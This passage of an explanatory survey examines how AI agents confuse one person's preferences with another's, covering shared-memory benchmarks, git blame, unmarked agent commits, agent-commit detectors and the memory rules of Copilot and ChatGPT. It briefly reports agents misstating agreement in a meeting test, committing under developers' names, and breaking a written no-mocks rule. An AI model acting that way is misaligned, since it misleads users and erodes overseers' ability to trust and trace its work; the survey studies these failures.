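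The audit probably missed many cases. It counted a copied preference as misuse only if it broke one of the requirements that the benchmark checks. If an agent followed Omar's habit on a point where Dana had never expressed a view, the audit wouldn't count it, although misattribution would usually look like this for a newcomer. Restricting the audit to failures matters less on MemoryCode, because nearly every output there counted as a failure (1,226 of 1,228 for Gemma).

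The rates also depend on the judge, Qwen 3.6, which graded its own outputs as well as those of the other three models. Asking it three times reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If two votes out of three had been enough, Gemma's rate on MemoryCode would have been 17.1 percent.

Misuse doesn't explain the whole drop in scores. Gemini lost 6 points on MemoryCode when it could see everyone's preferences, but the audit confirmed misuse in only 1.2 percent of its outputs. Even if those outputs had lost their entire scores, that would account for only about 1 point. Some of the remaining loss may be misuse that the judge overlooked. Another likely cause is that other people's entries took up to three of the ten places, so the agent saw fewer of its principal's rules. Missing rules do lower scores, since Qwen scored 3.2 points higher when it was given all of a user's extracted preferences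 at once than with ShareMem, which retrieves only some of them.

### Sharing the procedure and looking up the value

ShareMem's remedy is user-bound retrieval, which the software enforces so that an agent can't open another person's store. To keep personal details out of the shared procedures, the researchers instruct the model that writes those procedures to replace each detail with a placeholder.

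In Dana's company, this might work as follows. Omar liked his agent to commit finished code straight away. After his agent had successfully added an export function, a model would write up the procedure:

- Find the existing export functions and match their structure.
- Add an entry to the company's audit log.
- Look up whether {the principal} wants to review changes before a commit.
- Test the function on a month of invoices.

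This write-up first goes into Omar's own collection of procedures. A second model then decides whether to add it to the shared pool, merge it with a similar procedure or leave it out.

When Dana asks for her export function, her agent retrieves up to five procedures from her own collection and the shared pool combined, including Omar's. Omar's procedure prompts it to search her preferences about commits. If she told it in an earlier project that she wants to see changes first, it finds that entry and shows her the code. An agent that searched everyone's preferences might have found Omar's preference instead, since it concerned the same export functions, and committed the code without asking.

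The procedures seem to help mainly by showing the agent what to look up. In a test with Qwen on MemoryCode, adding procedures raised the score by 9.5 points when the agent could search for more preferences while it worked, but by only 1.4 points when it had just the initial ten. Without search, the agent also had to answer in a single turn, so some of the difference may be due to having less opportunity to work on the code.

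The total gain from sharing was modest. ShareMem scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher on MemoryCode, 1.3 to 2.5 points higher on VitaBench and 2.4 to 4.1 points higher on Mind2Web than an agent that used only its principal's own preferences and procedures. On Mind2Web, the researchers had deliberately set up the data so that no user had experience with the websites in their test tasks. When they redistributed the examples so that nearly all users had such experience, the benefit disappeared (−0.1 points). Giving an agent access to its principal's own preferences raised the MemoryCode score by at least 54 points for every model, far more than sharing did.

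### What user-bound retrieval leaves open

Besides shared accounts, user-bound retrieval has a gap with new users, whose stores are empty. ShareMem would help Dana's agent work out which questions to ask her, but it couldn't supply the answers. The researchers instruct the agent not to assume missing details, and to ask the user only if an essential one can't be found elsewhere. This is sensible, but the agent still has to decide what is essential. A flight's cabin class probably is, and so is a row limit that could cut off invoices.

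User-bound retrieval also doesn't change what an agent reads outside its memory. Omar's abbreviated names and 5,000-row limit are in the code, so Dana's agent will see them whichever store it searches. If it finds no preference about row limits in her store, it might copy the limit from the nearest function.

Separating procedures from values doesn't fully separate group conventions from personal preferences either. The audit log entry is a step in the procedure, so it would correctly be shared with Dana. But the instructions for writing up procedures would probably replace the semicolons that the accounting program needs with a placeholder. Dana's agent would then look for a separator in her personal store and might use commas. A team's fixed values need their own store, which is one reason for the broader scopes in Wang and colleagues' memory system.

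A model can also spread bad habits by recording them as procedures. If nobody complains about the silent error handling in Omar's project, the model could write it up as a method that worked and pass it on to everyone in the company.

When Hu and colleagues replaced correct human demonstrations on Mind2Web with recordings of an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, ShareMem's lead over an agent using only its own user's history fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. For VitaBench, they used only fully successful tasks to produce procedures. This filter is useful, but it wouldn't catch silent errors, because a task with a silent error looks successful.

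### Separate stores or one pool

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up a memory, using synthetic users and seven combinations of models and agent software. The agents did coding, spreadsheet and other tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a short summary document after each one. Every user had four preferences for the document: file name, date format, section order and one type of markup to avoid, such as em dashes. Users stated these preferences only in the first of three rounds.

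| Memory | Tasks passed in round 3 | Document preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 11% |
| One store per pair of user and agent | 77.6% | 80% |
| One store per user | 80.4% | 37% |
| One store for everyone | 85.5% | 11% |
| One store for everyone, which can include personal information | 86.9% | 15% |
| Four scopes, with regular review | 89.8% | 89% |

A single memory store shared by all users helped agents complete tasks, but it preserved preferences no better than having no memory. In the basic version, the model that wrote the store was never given the personal part of each session, so most preferences probably never got into the store. Even when the model was given that part, and could have named the user in each entry, agents followed only 15 percent of the preferences.

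Keeping one store per user worked much worse for preferences than keeping one per user-agent pair, probably because the researchers had some users ask different agents for different formats. The narrowest of the four scopes covers this case.

These figures don't show how often agents followed someone else's preference, because a document with the wrong file name might have another user's format or just the model's default. The researchers did check whether one user's preferences ended up in memory that other users could read. When each agent had a single store that included personal information and was open to every user, 26 percent of the checks found a leaked preference, compared with between 1 and 5 percent for the versions with four scopes. Hu and colleagues' audit suggests that agents would act on only some of these leaked preferences.

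### When several people give instructions at once

Muses-Bench tests whether models can keep track of several people in the same conversation. Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, published in April 2026 and since updated to cover 26 models. They put everyone's messages into the single user role and labeled each one with its author, for example by adding a name and a colon or putting tags around the text.

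In one test, between two and ten colleagues give instructions at the same time, and each has a stated level of authority. The model should follow all the instructions if possible, and otherwise those of the person with higher authority. A program checks simple requirements, such as a 100-word limit on a report.

Most models were less accurate when the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 percent with compatible instructions to 86.8 percent with conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4 to 82.0 percent. GLM-5.3 lost only 3 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 percent.

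Confusing one person with another can't explain all of these drops. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave four models the conflict scenarios with only the most senior person's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by 6, so other people's instructions had been lowering their scores. GPT-5.2 did not improve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse, so the requests themselves were probably difficult for those two.

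Better labels didn't reliably help either. The researchers added a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6, while the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did about 7 points worse when a junior employee had the highest stated authority. It may have given senior people priority despite instructions that job titles didn't matter.

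A meeting-planning test in the same benchmark comes closer to misattribution. The agent has to find a time that suits several people. In one conversation, a participant, Rupert, rejected Wednesday at 10:30 because he had critical maintenance planned around that time. Llama-3-70B then wrote that the group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 and that the time worked for Rupert. When the researchers let one organiser speak for everyone, with the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested. They conclude that keeping track of the individual people is the main difficulty.

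Muses-Bench mostly tests instructions that people state openly, with their names attached. It doesn't test whether an agent infers a preference from someone's old work and applies it to the wrong person, so its results can't predict how often that happens. An agent may find an old preference easier to ignore than an order from a colleague in the same conversation. But nobody tells the agent to set the old preference aside, and the principal may not have given a competing instruction.

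### Households

Existing tests of household assistants mostly measure something other than misattribution, though these assistants seem well suited to studying it because several people use the same devices and want different things.

*PersONAL* (2025) gives robots requests such as "find Lily's backpack" in simulated homes. The robot has to find the right object using a description of the home that lists who owns what. Existing systems did far worse than people. The robot has to link objects to their owners, but it doesn't have to infer anyone's wishes.

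*MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) studied assistants that plan a week for three people in a shared home, an office or a care facility. Each scenario had 60 rules about preferences and schedules, with 12 conflicts between them. A system of several cooperating agents found more of the rules and resolved more of the conflicts than a single GPT-4 agent, which retrieved only about half of the rules. The researchers counted errors against a correct plan but did not separately count preferences assigned to the wrong person. One of the 12 people interviewed after trying the system complained that it sometimes favoured their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes did the opposite. The assistant may have attributed the preferences correctly but been inconsistent about whom to favour.

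In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as people get used to an assistant and give shorter commands. They simulated households of three people, each with their own usual settings. A resident might first ask the assistant to set the bedroom air conditioner to 26 degrees at ten in the evening, and later just ask it to take care of the air conditioner. To do this correctly, the assistant has to know who is speaking and what that person usually wants.

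When GPT-4o could search earlier commands, it carried out 93 percent of the complete commands correctly but only 56 percent of the shortest ones. Without the history, it carried out about 1 percent of the shortest commands correctly. In a second set of tests, where a person's preferred setting depended on conditions in the home, it carried out 51 percent of the shortest commands correctly. So mixing up residents is probably not the only reason short commands are difficult.

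The researchers examined 100 errors by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It ignored the history in 38 cases, left out the room or chose the wrong one in 39, and left out settings or got them wrong in 23. The researchers had no category for using another resident's settings, though some of these errors may have involved that. The dataset includes each resident's usual settings, so researchers could check how many of the wrong settings belonged to someone else in the household.

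## Studies of code repositories: who wrote inherited code, and did anyone choose it?

Researchers simulated the people in most of the memory experiments, so they knew whose preference was whose. An agent working on inherited code has to find out whose preferences the code reflects from the version history, which may contain a misleading name and often omits the reason for a choice.

### What a commit records

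Most software projects keep their history in Git, which records changes as commits. Each commit has an author, a committer, a date and a message. The committer is whoever added the change to the history, for example a maintainer who applies a volunteer's work. Some messages end with a co-author line, which credits another person or a tool.

Websites that host projects, such as GitHub, also keep discussions of proposed changes. A developer submits changes as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it before somebody merges it into the main version of the code.

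The author field can show who produced a line, but any reason for it, such as the mail server that led to Omar's row limit, would be in the commit messages or discussions. Many messages are too short to explain much. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories. Among those from June 2025 to August 2026 without an agent's signature, the median message was nine words long.

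Git blame shows the author and date of the last commit to change each line, but not the commit message or earlier versions of the line, so an agent has to look those up separately.

### Three lines and three misleading names

Here is a shortened, invented listing from Dana's export file. Mei is the teammate who insists on the audit log.

```
3f9a1c2  Mei   2026-03-04  12  MAX_ROWS = 5000
b72e0d8  Omar  2026-05-19  27  write_audit_log("export", user)
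e15c6a4  Omar  2026-08-11  41  except Exception: return EMPTY_FILE
```

An agent that took the names at face value would conclude, without enough evidence, that Mei wanted the row limit and that Omar wanted the audit log and the silent error handling.

In March, Mei ran a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code without changing what it does. It put spaces around the equals sign on line 12, which sets the row limit, so blame now shows her name there. That isn't evidence of her view of row limits. At most, it suggests that the team wants its code in a standard layout. Dana's agent can find out who set the limit by running blame on the version just before Mei's commit, which leads to Omar. Git can also ignore changes in spacing, or skip commits that a team has listed as formatting only. But Omar's name doesn't explain the limit, so the agent still needs to read his message or ask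 somebody who remembers the mail server.

**The audit log (line 27).** Omar developed this change in six commits on a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Mei reviewed it and added the audit log line herself. When Omar merged the branch, he squashed it, combining the six commits into one under his own name. From blame alone, the agent can conclude that somebody on the branch added the line and that it got into the main version, but not that Omar wanted it. If the pull request still exists, Mei's comment there that every export must be logged would show that logging is a group convention.

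An agent can't count on reconstructing separate commits after they have been squashed. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, squashed 800 real series of commits from ten Python projects and asked coding agents to divide the changes up again. The best agent scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 1 matches the developers' own. Developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways, so a perfect score isn't the right target. But each series had only one author, so the agents didn't have to work out who had made which change.

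Omar's coding agent wrote the silent error handling on line 41 and committed it with his Git settings. The listing shows only that somebody or something using Omar's name added it, so Dana's agent shouldn't treat it as anyone's preference unless it finds a message or conversation in which Omar expressed one.

### How often blame finds the origin

Researchers can check blame against bugs, because developers sometimes record which commit caused one, but nobody has a list of people's true preferences to check it against. SZZ, a common method, starts from the commit that fixed a bug, runs blame on the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and treats the commits that last touched those lines as possible causes of the bug.

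Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, tested this on 2,102 bug fixes, of which 1,500 came from the Linux kernel and the rest from other open-source projects. Some bugs had several causes, so there were 2,272 commits to find:

| Where the commit that introduced the bug was | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that blame returned | 57.2% |
| Earlier in the history than those commits | 10.3% |
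| Later than those commits, but before the fix | 17.7% |
| Nowhere blame could look, because the fix only added lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

Blame found 57 percent directly, and 28 percent (the second and third rows) needed a longer search through the history. Only the 10.3 percent resemble Mei's formatting commit, where a later edit can hide the origin. In the 17.7 percent, a newer change caused the bug, sometimes in another part of the program. For instance, changing a setting may expose a fault in older code. Omar's row limit went wrong in a similar way, because his line stayed the same while the company retired the mail server.

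Tracing 80 percent of the earlier commits would require going back through as many as 24 commits to the same files. In 37 percent of the cases where blame returned the right commit, it also returned others, and someone still had to choose between them.

These figures are only a proxy for how well blame would trace a preference. A developer can identify the cause of a bug afterwards, but a line of code may not reflect anyone's preference at all. Bug fixes also tend to concern a few faulty lines, while an agent inferring someone's style reads whole files, including parts that a formatter has processed many times. The last editor could therefore differ from the originator more often for style than for bugs, or less often.

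### Agent work under people's names

Coding agents differ in how often they mark the commits they make. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a co-author line naming Claude to its commits. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this line to collect almost 7.8 million GitHub commits made over 13 months. OpenAI's Codex normally adds no such line. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), its commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2 percent carry any marker.

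A missing marker is weak evidence that a person wrote the code, because settings also affect whether AI tools are credited. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code users can replace the co-author line with any text, and that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users turn its line off. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases.

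There's one project in which we know what wrote every commit. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, used agents to turn a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Language models wrote all 126,367 lines and made all 2,778 commits. The people set the goals, decided what to do when the code and the published proof disagreed, and audited the result. Yet the history looks like this:

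| Author in the history | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

83.3 percent of the commits were made under people's accounts, and an agent reading only the author field would credit all of these to people. An agent that also checked the co-author lines would still credit people with more than 70 percent of the commits.

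Lu and colleagues attribute the unmarked commits to inherited credentials. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the computer without verifying who is making the commit, and an agent that runs in a developer's terminal uses the same settings. When the agent commits its work, Git records the developer as the author, even if nobody is trying to hide the agent's role. The team gave its agents their own accounts and co-author lines only later in the project.

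Review discussions had the same problem. In Lu and colleagues' repository, automated agents had posted 782 of the 790 replies to comments on particular lines of code under developers' accounts. A later agent searching these discussions for the reasons behind a line could mistake another agent's explanation for a developer's.

People made decisions in this project, and the team recorded many of them elsewhere. Whenever an agent suspected an error in the published proof, it filed a note with a proposed correction. The supervisors then decided whether to correct the proof, repair the code or close the note. These 25 notes are much better evidence of what the supervisors wanted than the supervisors' names on 2,314 commits.

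This is a single project that deliberately left the writing to agents, so its percentages can't be applied to ordinary repositories, where people still write some of the code. But it shows that nearly three quarters of the commits in a repository can be unmarked and under people's names even when no person wrote any of the code.

A person's choices can also be mistaken for an agent's. A commit with an agent's name may contain choices that a person dictated, and people often alter an agent's code afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code pull requests in which 45.1 percent of the merged ones were changed further, sometimes to fit project conventions. If a person made such a correction, it is better evidence of their wishes than code they left alone, because they cared enough to change it.

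### Detecting agents when the signatures are missing

A study by Horikawa and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested whether an agent could recognise other agents' work from the commit itself, which would help if signatures are unreliable.

The researchers labelled commits by five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) from their accounts and co-author lines. They left out Codex because these labels don't identify its work. They then masked the signatures and trained detectors to tell the agents' commits from people's. The detectors could use the commit message, the kinds of files changed, the size of the change and the code itself. The researchers tested them on repositories not used for training, where agents had made 5.9 percent of the commits.

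Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector scored the agent's higher 86 percent of the time. But human commits were 16 times as common, so even a small error rate among them produced more false detections than correct ones. At the threshold the researchers had chosen on separate data, the detector found half of the agents' commits, but two thirds of the commits it flagged were written by people.

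The researchers also considered what would happen if a maintainer reviewed only the 1 percent of commits that looked most suspicious. At that threshold, their main detector had a precision of 0.316 and a recall of 0.053. In a test set of 2.7 million commits, it would flag about 27,000, of which some 8,500 came from agents, and miss more than 150,000 other agent commits. This would still help a maintainer choose what to review first, since only 5.9 percent of a random selection would be agent commits. But if Dana's agent ignored a preference every time this detector flagged a commit, it would be wrong about the author in about two cases out of three.

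A current language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, didn't reliably identify agents' commits. Horikawa and colleagues gave it 16 labelled examples and asked it to judge 4,000 commits. It caught 79 percent of the agents' commits, but if the sample had contained the same share of them as the repositories do, only about 14 percent of the commits it flagged would have been written by agents.

The detectors relied mostly on how the agents described their changes. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Among commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the main detector's ranking score for Claude Code fell from 0.79 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. So the code in a file, which is what an agent mostly reads when it infers a style, contains few signs of whether a person or an agent wrote it.

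Detectors also go out of date. When the researchers trained one without any Claude Code commits, it found only 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits at the chosen threshold. The ranking score for Copilot dropped from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months and later recovered, possibly because fewer of Copilot's messages followed a standard template for a while. Human-written commit messages have also become longer since 2020, which may make them harder to distinguish from agents' messages.

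Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections. The "human" commits are those without a recognised signature, so they probably include some unmarked agent work, and the true precision could be higher than 0.316. The researchers say they don't know which way such labelling errors bias the results overall.

They conclude that tools should record an agent's involvement when it makes a commit, because later detection can't recover a signature that someone has removed. They suggest that projects require a co-author line and automatically reject commits without the required disclosure. They recommend that makers of agents use signed metadata that survives edits and squashed merges, since users can easily delete a line in a commit message.

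Commits without an agent's signature can lead to arguments that nobody can settle about whether AI wrote the code. In one reported case, a contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's signature on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had only autocompleted code.

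### Habits that perhaps nobody chose

Even if we know that an agent wrote some code, a person may have asked the agent to write it that way. To find habits that come from the agents themselves, researchers can look for choices that agents make more often than people do.

Hora and Robbes (2026) studied one such choice in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* Tests are small programs that check whether other code works. If a test of Omar's export function needs a mail server, a programmer can replace the real server with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but if a project overuses mocks, its tests may pass even though the real parts don't work together.

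Hora and Robbes analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained instruction files for coding agents. Of the test commits marked as an agent's, 36 percent added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the other test commits.

Part of the gap arises because projects differ in both how active agents are and how much they use mocks. The difference shrank when Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors in the same repository. In 179 repositories with many agent commits, the typical share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other contributors, which they class as a small effect. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, the shares were 27 and 24 percent, which they class as negligible. Unmarked agent commits count as human in this comparison, which could hide part of a real difference.

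So agents probably have a modest habit of adding mocks, at least in projects where they do a lot of the work. This doesn't show that nobody chose the mocks. A developer may have asked for tests that run without a network, or the agent may have had no access to a real mail server and no other option.

Some projects have written rules about mocking, which makes their tests easier to interpret. The instruction file of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, tells agents to mock external services, so mocks of those services in its tests reflect a written convention. The project has one of the highest numbers of agent commits that add mocks. The instruction file of Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate web browsers, forbids mocks except for the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that repository, but two of them seemed to break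 the rule. A later agent that copied those two would be repeating a practice the project had explicitly rejected.

Rules about mocks are rare. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 instruction files for Claude Code on GitHub, of which 102,000 mentioned tests but only 13,000 mentioned mocks. In most projects, then, an agent has to guess from the existing tests whether to use mocks.

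Suppose Omar's agent writes 40 tests with mocks and commits them under his name. Dana's agent reads them, concludes that the owner prefers mocks, and writes and commits 20 more under her name. The next agent finds 60 tests that seem to show two people choosing mocks, but neither Omar nor Dana has ever expressed a view on mocks. An assistant that keeps a memory for the whole repository could then store the habit as a rule.

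An agent's habits also weaken the evidence from code under the principal's own name. In the earlier example with ten camelCase names, suppose the file is under Dana's name and there's a 60 percent chance that she wrote it herself. If the other possible author were a person with unrelated tastes, the odds that Dana prefers camelCase would be 4 to 1. If it were a coding agent that always uses camelCase unless told otherwise, and Dana gave it no instructions, the odds would be about 1.5 to 1. A person who slips on average once in ten names has only a 35 percent chance of writing ten without a slip, while the agent always does. A more uniform file therefore looks more like the agent's work. If Dana had told the agent which style to use, the names would reflect her preference even though she hadn't typed them.

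Some evidence supports individual steps of this loop. Hora and Robbes show that agents add somewhat more mocks, and Lopopolo's account of the OpenAI project describes Codex copying uneven patterns already in the code. Lin and colleagues point out that some systems for repairing and searching code already read the commit history, so the histories that agents produce today can become input for later agents. But Hora and Robbes did not test whether later agents copy the mocks or attribute them to the owner.

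To test whether an agent mistakes inherited code for the owner's preference, researchers could prepare two copies of a repository that differ only in whether an agent's earlier tests use mocks. They could ask a new agent to write more tests in each, then ask it what the owner prefers or inspect what it saves to memory. Using mocks more often in the copy that already has them would show copying. Also saying or saving that the owner prefers mocks would show misattribution. Researchers could then change the author's name in the history from the owner's to an agent's to see whether the new agent takes authorship into account.

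### Linking lines to conversations

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that the company behind the Cursor editor published in January, proposes a standard record of which code came from AI. A record can contain:

- the commit it belongs to, and the tool that made it;
- the files, and the ranges of lines within each file;
- the type of contributor for each range (human, AI, mixed or unknown), and the model if there was one;
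- a link to the conversation that produced the lines, and links to related material such as the prompt.

To look up line 41 of Dana's export file, a program would run blame to find the commit that last changed the line, then search that commit's record for the range that includes it. The record could show that a particular model wrote lines 38 to 41 and link to Omar's conversation with that model. The link is the most useful part for finding out what Omar wanted, because the conversation may contain his request.

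The lookup starts with blame, so it has the same weaknesses. For line 12, it would lead to Mei's formatting commit, but any record of how the limit came about would belong to an older commit. A record can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the lines, which lets a program recognise them after they move. Reformatting the lines would change the hash unless the tool ignored spacing when computing it.

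The specification lets each tool handle merges and rewritten histories in its own way. Squashing creates a new commit, so somebody has to carry the old records over to it. Some version control systems make this easier. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same when a developer revises the change.

Adoption is at an early stage. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, advised teams in April to assess tools that implement the Agent Trace specification. It reported that two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode, support the specification and named Git AI as an implementation, but gave no figures on how many projects use any of them. It also noted that git blame can't show whether a person, an AI or both made a change, which is information that Agent Trace and Git AI are meant to provide.

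Neither the person the agent was working for nor that person's approval has a field of its own in the specification. The smallest valid record needs little more than a date, a file and a range of lines marked as AI. Such a record could keep Dana's agent from taking the error handling for Omar's own typing, but it would look the same in all of these cases:

- Omar told the agent that an export must never crash and should return an empty file instead.
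- Omar asked for an export function, the agent chose the error handling, and he merged the code without reading it.
- Omar read the code, disliked the error handling and meant to fix it later.

The line follows someone's wish in the first case, reflects nobody's wish in the second, and goes against a wish in the third. If the link to the conversation works, Dana's agent can recognise the first case and perhaps the third. But the link is optional, and the conversation may be private or may disappear when Omar's account closes. If Omar never mentioned errors, it is unclear whether he chose the line, just as it is unclear whether a user chose an assistant's suggestion that a memory system stored as the user's choice.

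A merge shows that a person or an automated process with permission let the change in, but it doesn't settle whether anyone chose the code. In Lu and colleagues' project, agents merged changes themselves once they had passed review. Even a careful human reviewer may approve a pull request because it works, without endorsing every choice in it.

Agent Trace has an open field for additional data, so a tool could record whom the agent was working for, which choices that person asked for and which they approved. An agent could also put this in the commit message without a new standard, for example: "Omar asked for an order export. The agent chose the error handling, and he has not reviewed it." A note this short would fit easily in Claude Code's typical 73-word message.

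## Product documentation: how deployed assistants separate personal from shared memory

Open-source projects are still working out how a commit should record whose wishes it carries out. Commercial assistants already have some rules, because vendors have to decide who can read stored preferences before anyone saves one. Vendors document these rules and their defaults, but not how often an assistant saves something under the wrong person. GitHub states that its assistant "uses its best judgment" to confirm that a stored preference still applies, but testing would be needed to measure how good that judgment is.

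The rules also change quickly. OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025 and began retiring them in July 2026. The rules described below applied in mid to late 2026.

### GitHub Copilot: facts about code and preferences of people

Copilot Memory lets GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keep information between sessions. It is a public preview on paid plans, with two kinds of entry:

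- Repository-level facts, such as coding conventions and build commands, apply to a single repository. Everyone who uses Copilot Memory there gets them.
- User-level preferences, such as a preferred commit style, follow one person across repositories and don't affect colleagues. Copilot can infer them as well as save what the person states.

At first, Copilot Memory stored information only at the repository level. GitHub added user-level preferences for individual plans in May 2026 (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*) and for company plans in June (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*).

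Copilot stores each repository fact with citations to the code that supports it. It uses a fact only after checking that the cited code on the current branch still supports it. This is a sensible way to catch outdated facts about code, but it doesn't stop the assistant from applying one teammate's habits to another.

Suppose Copilot, while working for Omar, stored four facts about export functions: they have abbreviated names, write to the audit log, return an empty file on errors and stop at 5,000 rows. When Dana asks for an export function, Copilot finds all four patterns in the cited code, so all four facts pass its check. The team wants only the audit logging. The row limit passes even though the mail server has been retired, because retiring it didn't change any code.

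A citation shows only that the code has a pattern. It would support "existing exports stop at 5,000 rows", but not "exports must stop at 5,000 rows", and a model writing a short memory entry could easily turn the first into the second. If Dana removes the limit, the citation should fail on her branch and Copilot should stop using the fact, but by then somebody has already noticed the problem.

Copilot can also learn facts from pull requests that the team closed without merging. GitHub relies on the same check to keep these facts from having any effect unless the current code supports them. But if Mei rejects a new export function because it hides errors, Copilot may still store that pattern as a fact, and Omar's older export function could then support it despite Mei's objection.

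Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and using an entry after a successful check can restart the 28-day period. Frequent use can therefore keep a fact about clipped names in memory for years, while Copilot would delete a real convention for the annual tax export long before the next export.

### Choosing the scope when saving

Only people with write access to a repository can cause Copilot to store facts about it. This prevents outsiders from adding facts, but Omar had write access. If he told Copilot to remember that function names should be short, it might not be clear whether he was speaking for himself or for the team. If Copilot saved his personal preference at the repository level, it would reach every colleague who uses memory there.

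According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, the prompt that asks permission to save an entry now shows whether the entry will be a personal preference or a fact visible to all contributors. This should prevent some mistakes, but Omar has little reason to read the prompt closely, because he gets short names in this repository either way. Dana, who would be affected by his answer, doesn't see the prompt.

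The documentation for VS Code, a code editor that can use the same memory service, advises people to name the scope in their request, for instance by starting with "across all my repositories".

An entry can also be too narrow. If Copilot saves the audit log rule as Mei's personal preference, it won't remind Dana of the rule.

Copilot's code review uses repository facts and ignores personal preferences. GitHub doesn't explain why, but a good reason is that a review should apply standards shared by the code's author and the person requesting the review. If Omar asked for a review of Dana's code and Copilot applied his preferences, it could ask her to rename her functions to suit him.

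But this works only if the repository facts are shared standards. GitHub says these facts can help spot inconsistent patterns in a pull request. If Omar's naming style were stored as a fact, a review could flag Dana's `exportOrder` as inconsistent. As a newcomer, she would probably rename it `exp_ord`, adding another example of the supposed convention to the code.

If a user asks Copilot to correct an entry in shared memory, it votes the old entry down and saves a replacement. If she asks it to forget an entry, it only votes the entry down. Permanently deleting an entry requires someone with administrative rights to remove it in the repository's settings, which deletes it for everyone.

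On company plans, the organisation that pays for a user's Copilot licence owns that user's personal preferences, and its administrators can view, export and delete them. Copilot retrieves only preferences that belong to the organisation currently paying. A contractor with two clients would therefore have two sets of preferences. This suits someone who has to write differently for each client, but they have to teach Copilot their common preferences twice.

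### ChatGPT: one memory per account

ChatGPT's memory is tied to an account. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions written by the user), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. An inbox also contains other people's words, so ChatGPT could infer someone else's wishes even from an account with one user.

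OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* states that members of a company workspace can't share memories or transfer them to one another. This is user-bound retrieval with the account as the boundary, so if Omar and Dana have separate accounts, his stored preferences can't reach her through ChatGPT's memory, even if the model misreads labels.

Account-level memory can't separate family members who share one login. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use remembered details such as dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search, so if Ines shares an account with Paul, who is vegetarian, her search may favor vegetarian restaurants. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account, so it could call her Paul if the account is in his name.

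OpenAI provides some tools that would help Ines notice the misattribution. Below a response, ChatGPT may list sources that shaped it, such as a past chat or a saved memory. Ines could open the chat, see that Paul wrote it and mark it as not relevant, but the list may be incomplete. Correcting the account's memory is awkward when two people depend on it. If Ines deletes the vegetarian entry, Paul loses it too, and if she deletes only the old chat, a saved memory made from it may remain. For a single question, she could use a temporary chat without personalization, which neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones.

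A person who joins a business workspace can choose to merge a personal account into it. The merge moves all the account's conversations and memories and can't be undone. If Ines merged the account she shares with Paul, his preferences would become part of her work assistant's memory.

In *Multi-Profile Memory and Separate Interaction Styles in ChatGPT*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's user forum, Igor asked for several profiles under one account, each with its own memory, to prevent "memory mixing" between, for example, parents and children. He didn't describe a particular mistake, so the post shows only that at least one customer saw the problem. Song, You and Lee's interviews suggest that profiles would help less than he hoped, since people often watched on somebody else's profile.

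Families can get much of this by having separate accounts. OpenAI also lets parents link a teenager's account and manage its memory settings. But people who share an account to save money would have to pay for more subscriptions or use free accounts.

### Shared projects and group chats in ChatGPT

A ChatGPT project keeps related chats, files and instructions together. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, sharing a project limits it to its own contents, so it can't use members' personal memories or custom instructions, and chats outside the project can't use what is inside it. Free accounts can share a project with up to five collaborators. Ines and Paul could keep holiday plans in a shared project and everything else in their own accounts.

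Inside a shared project, ChatGPT can use any member's chats to answer the others. If Omar once asked for short bullet points, that request is part of the context when Dana asks for a summary. A profile icon shows who created each chat, so a person can trace the request to Omar. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model also gets this information when it uses the chat.

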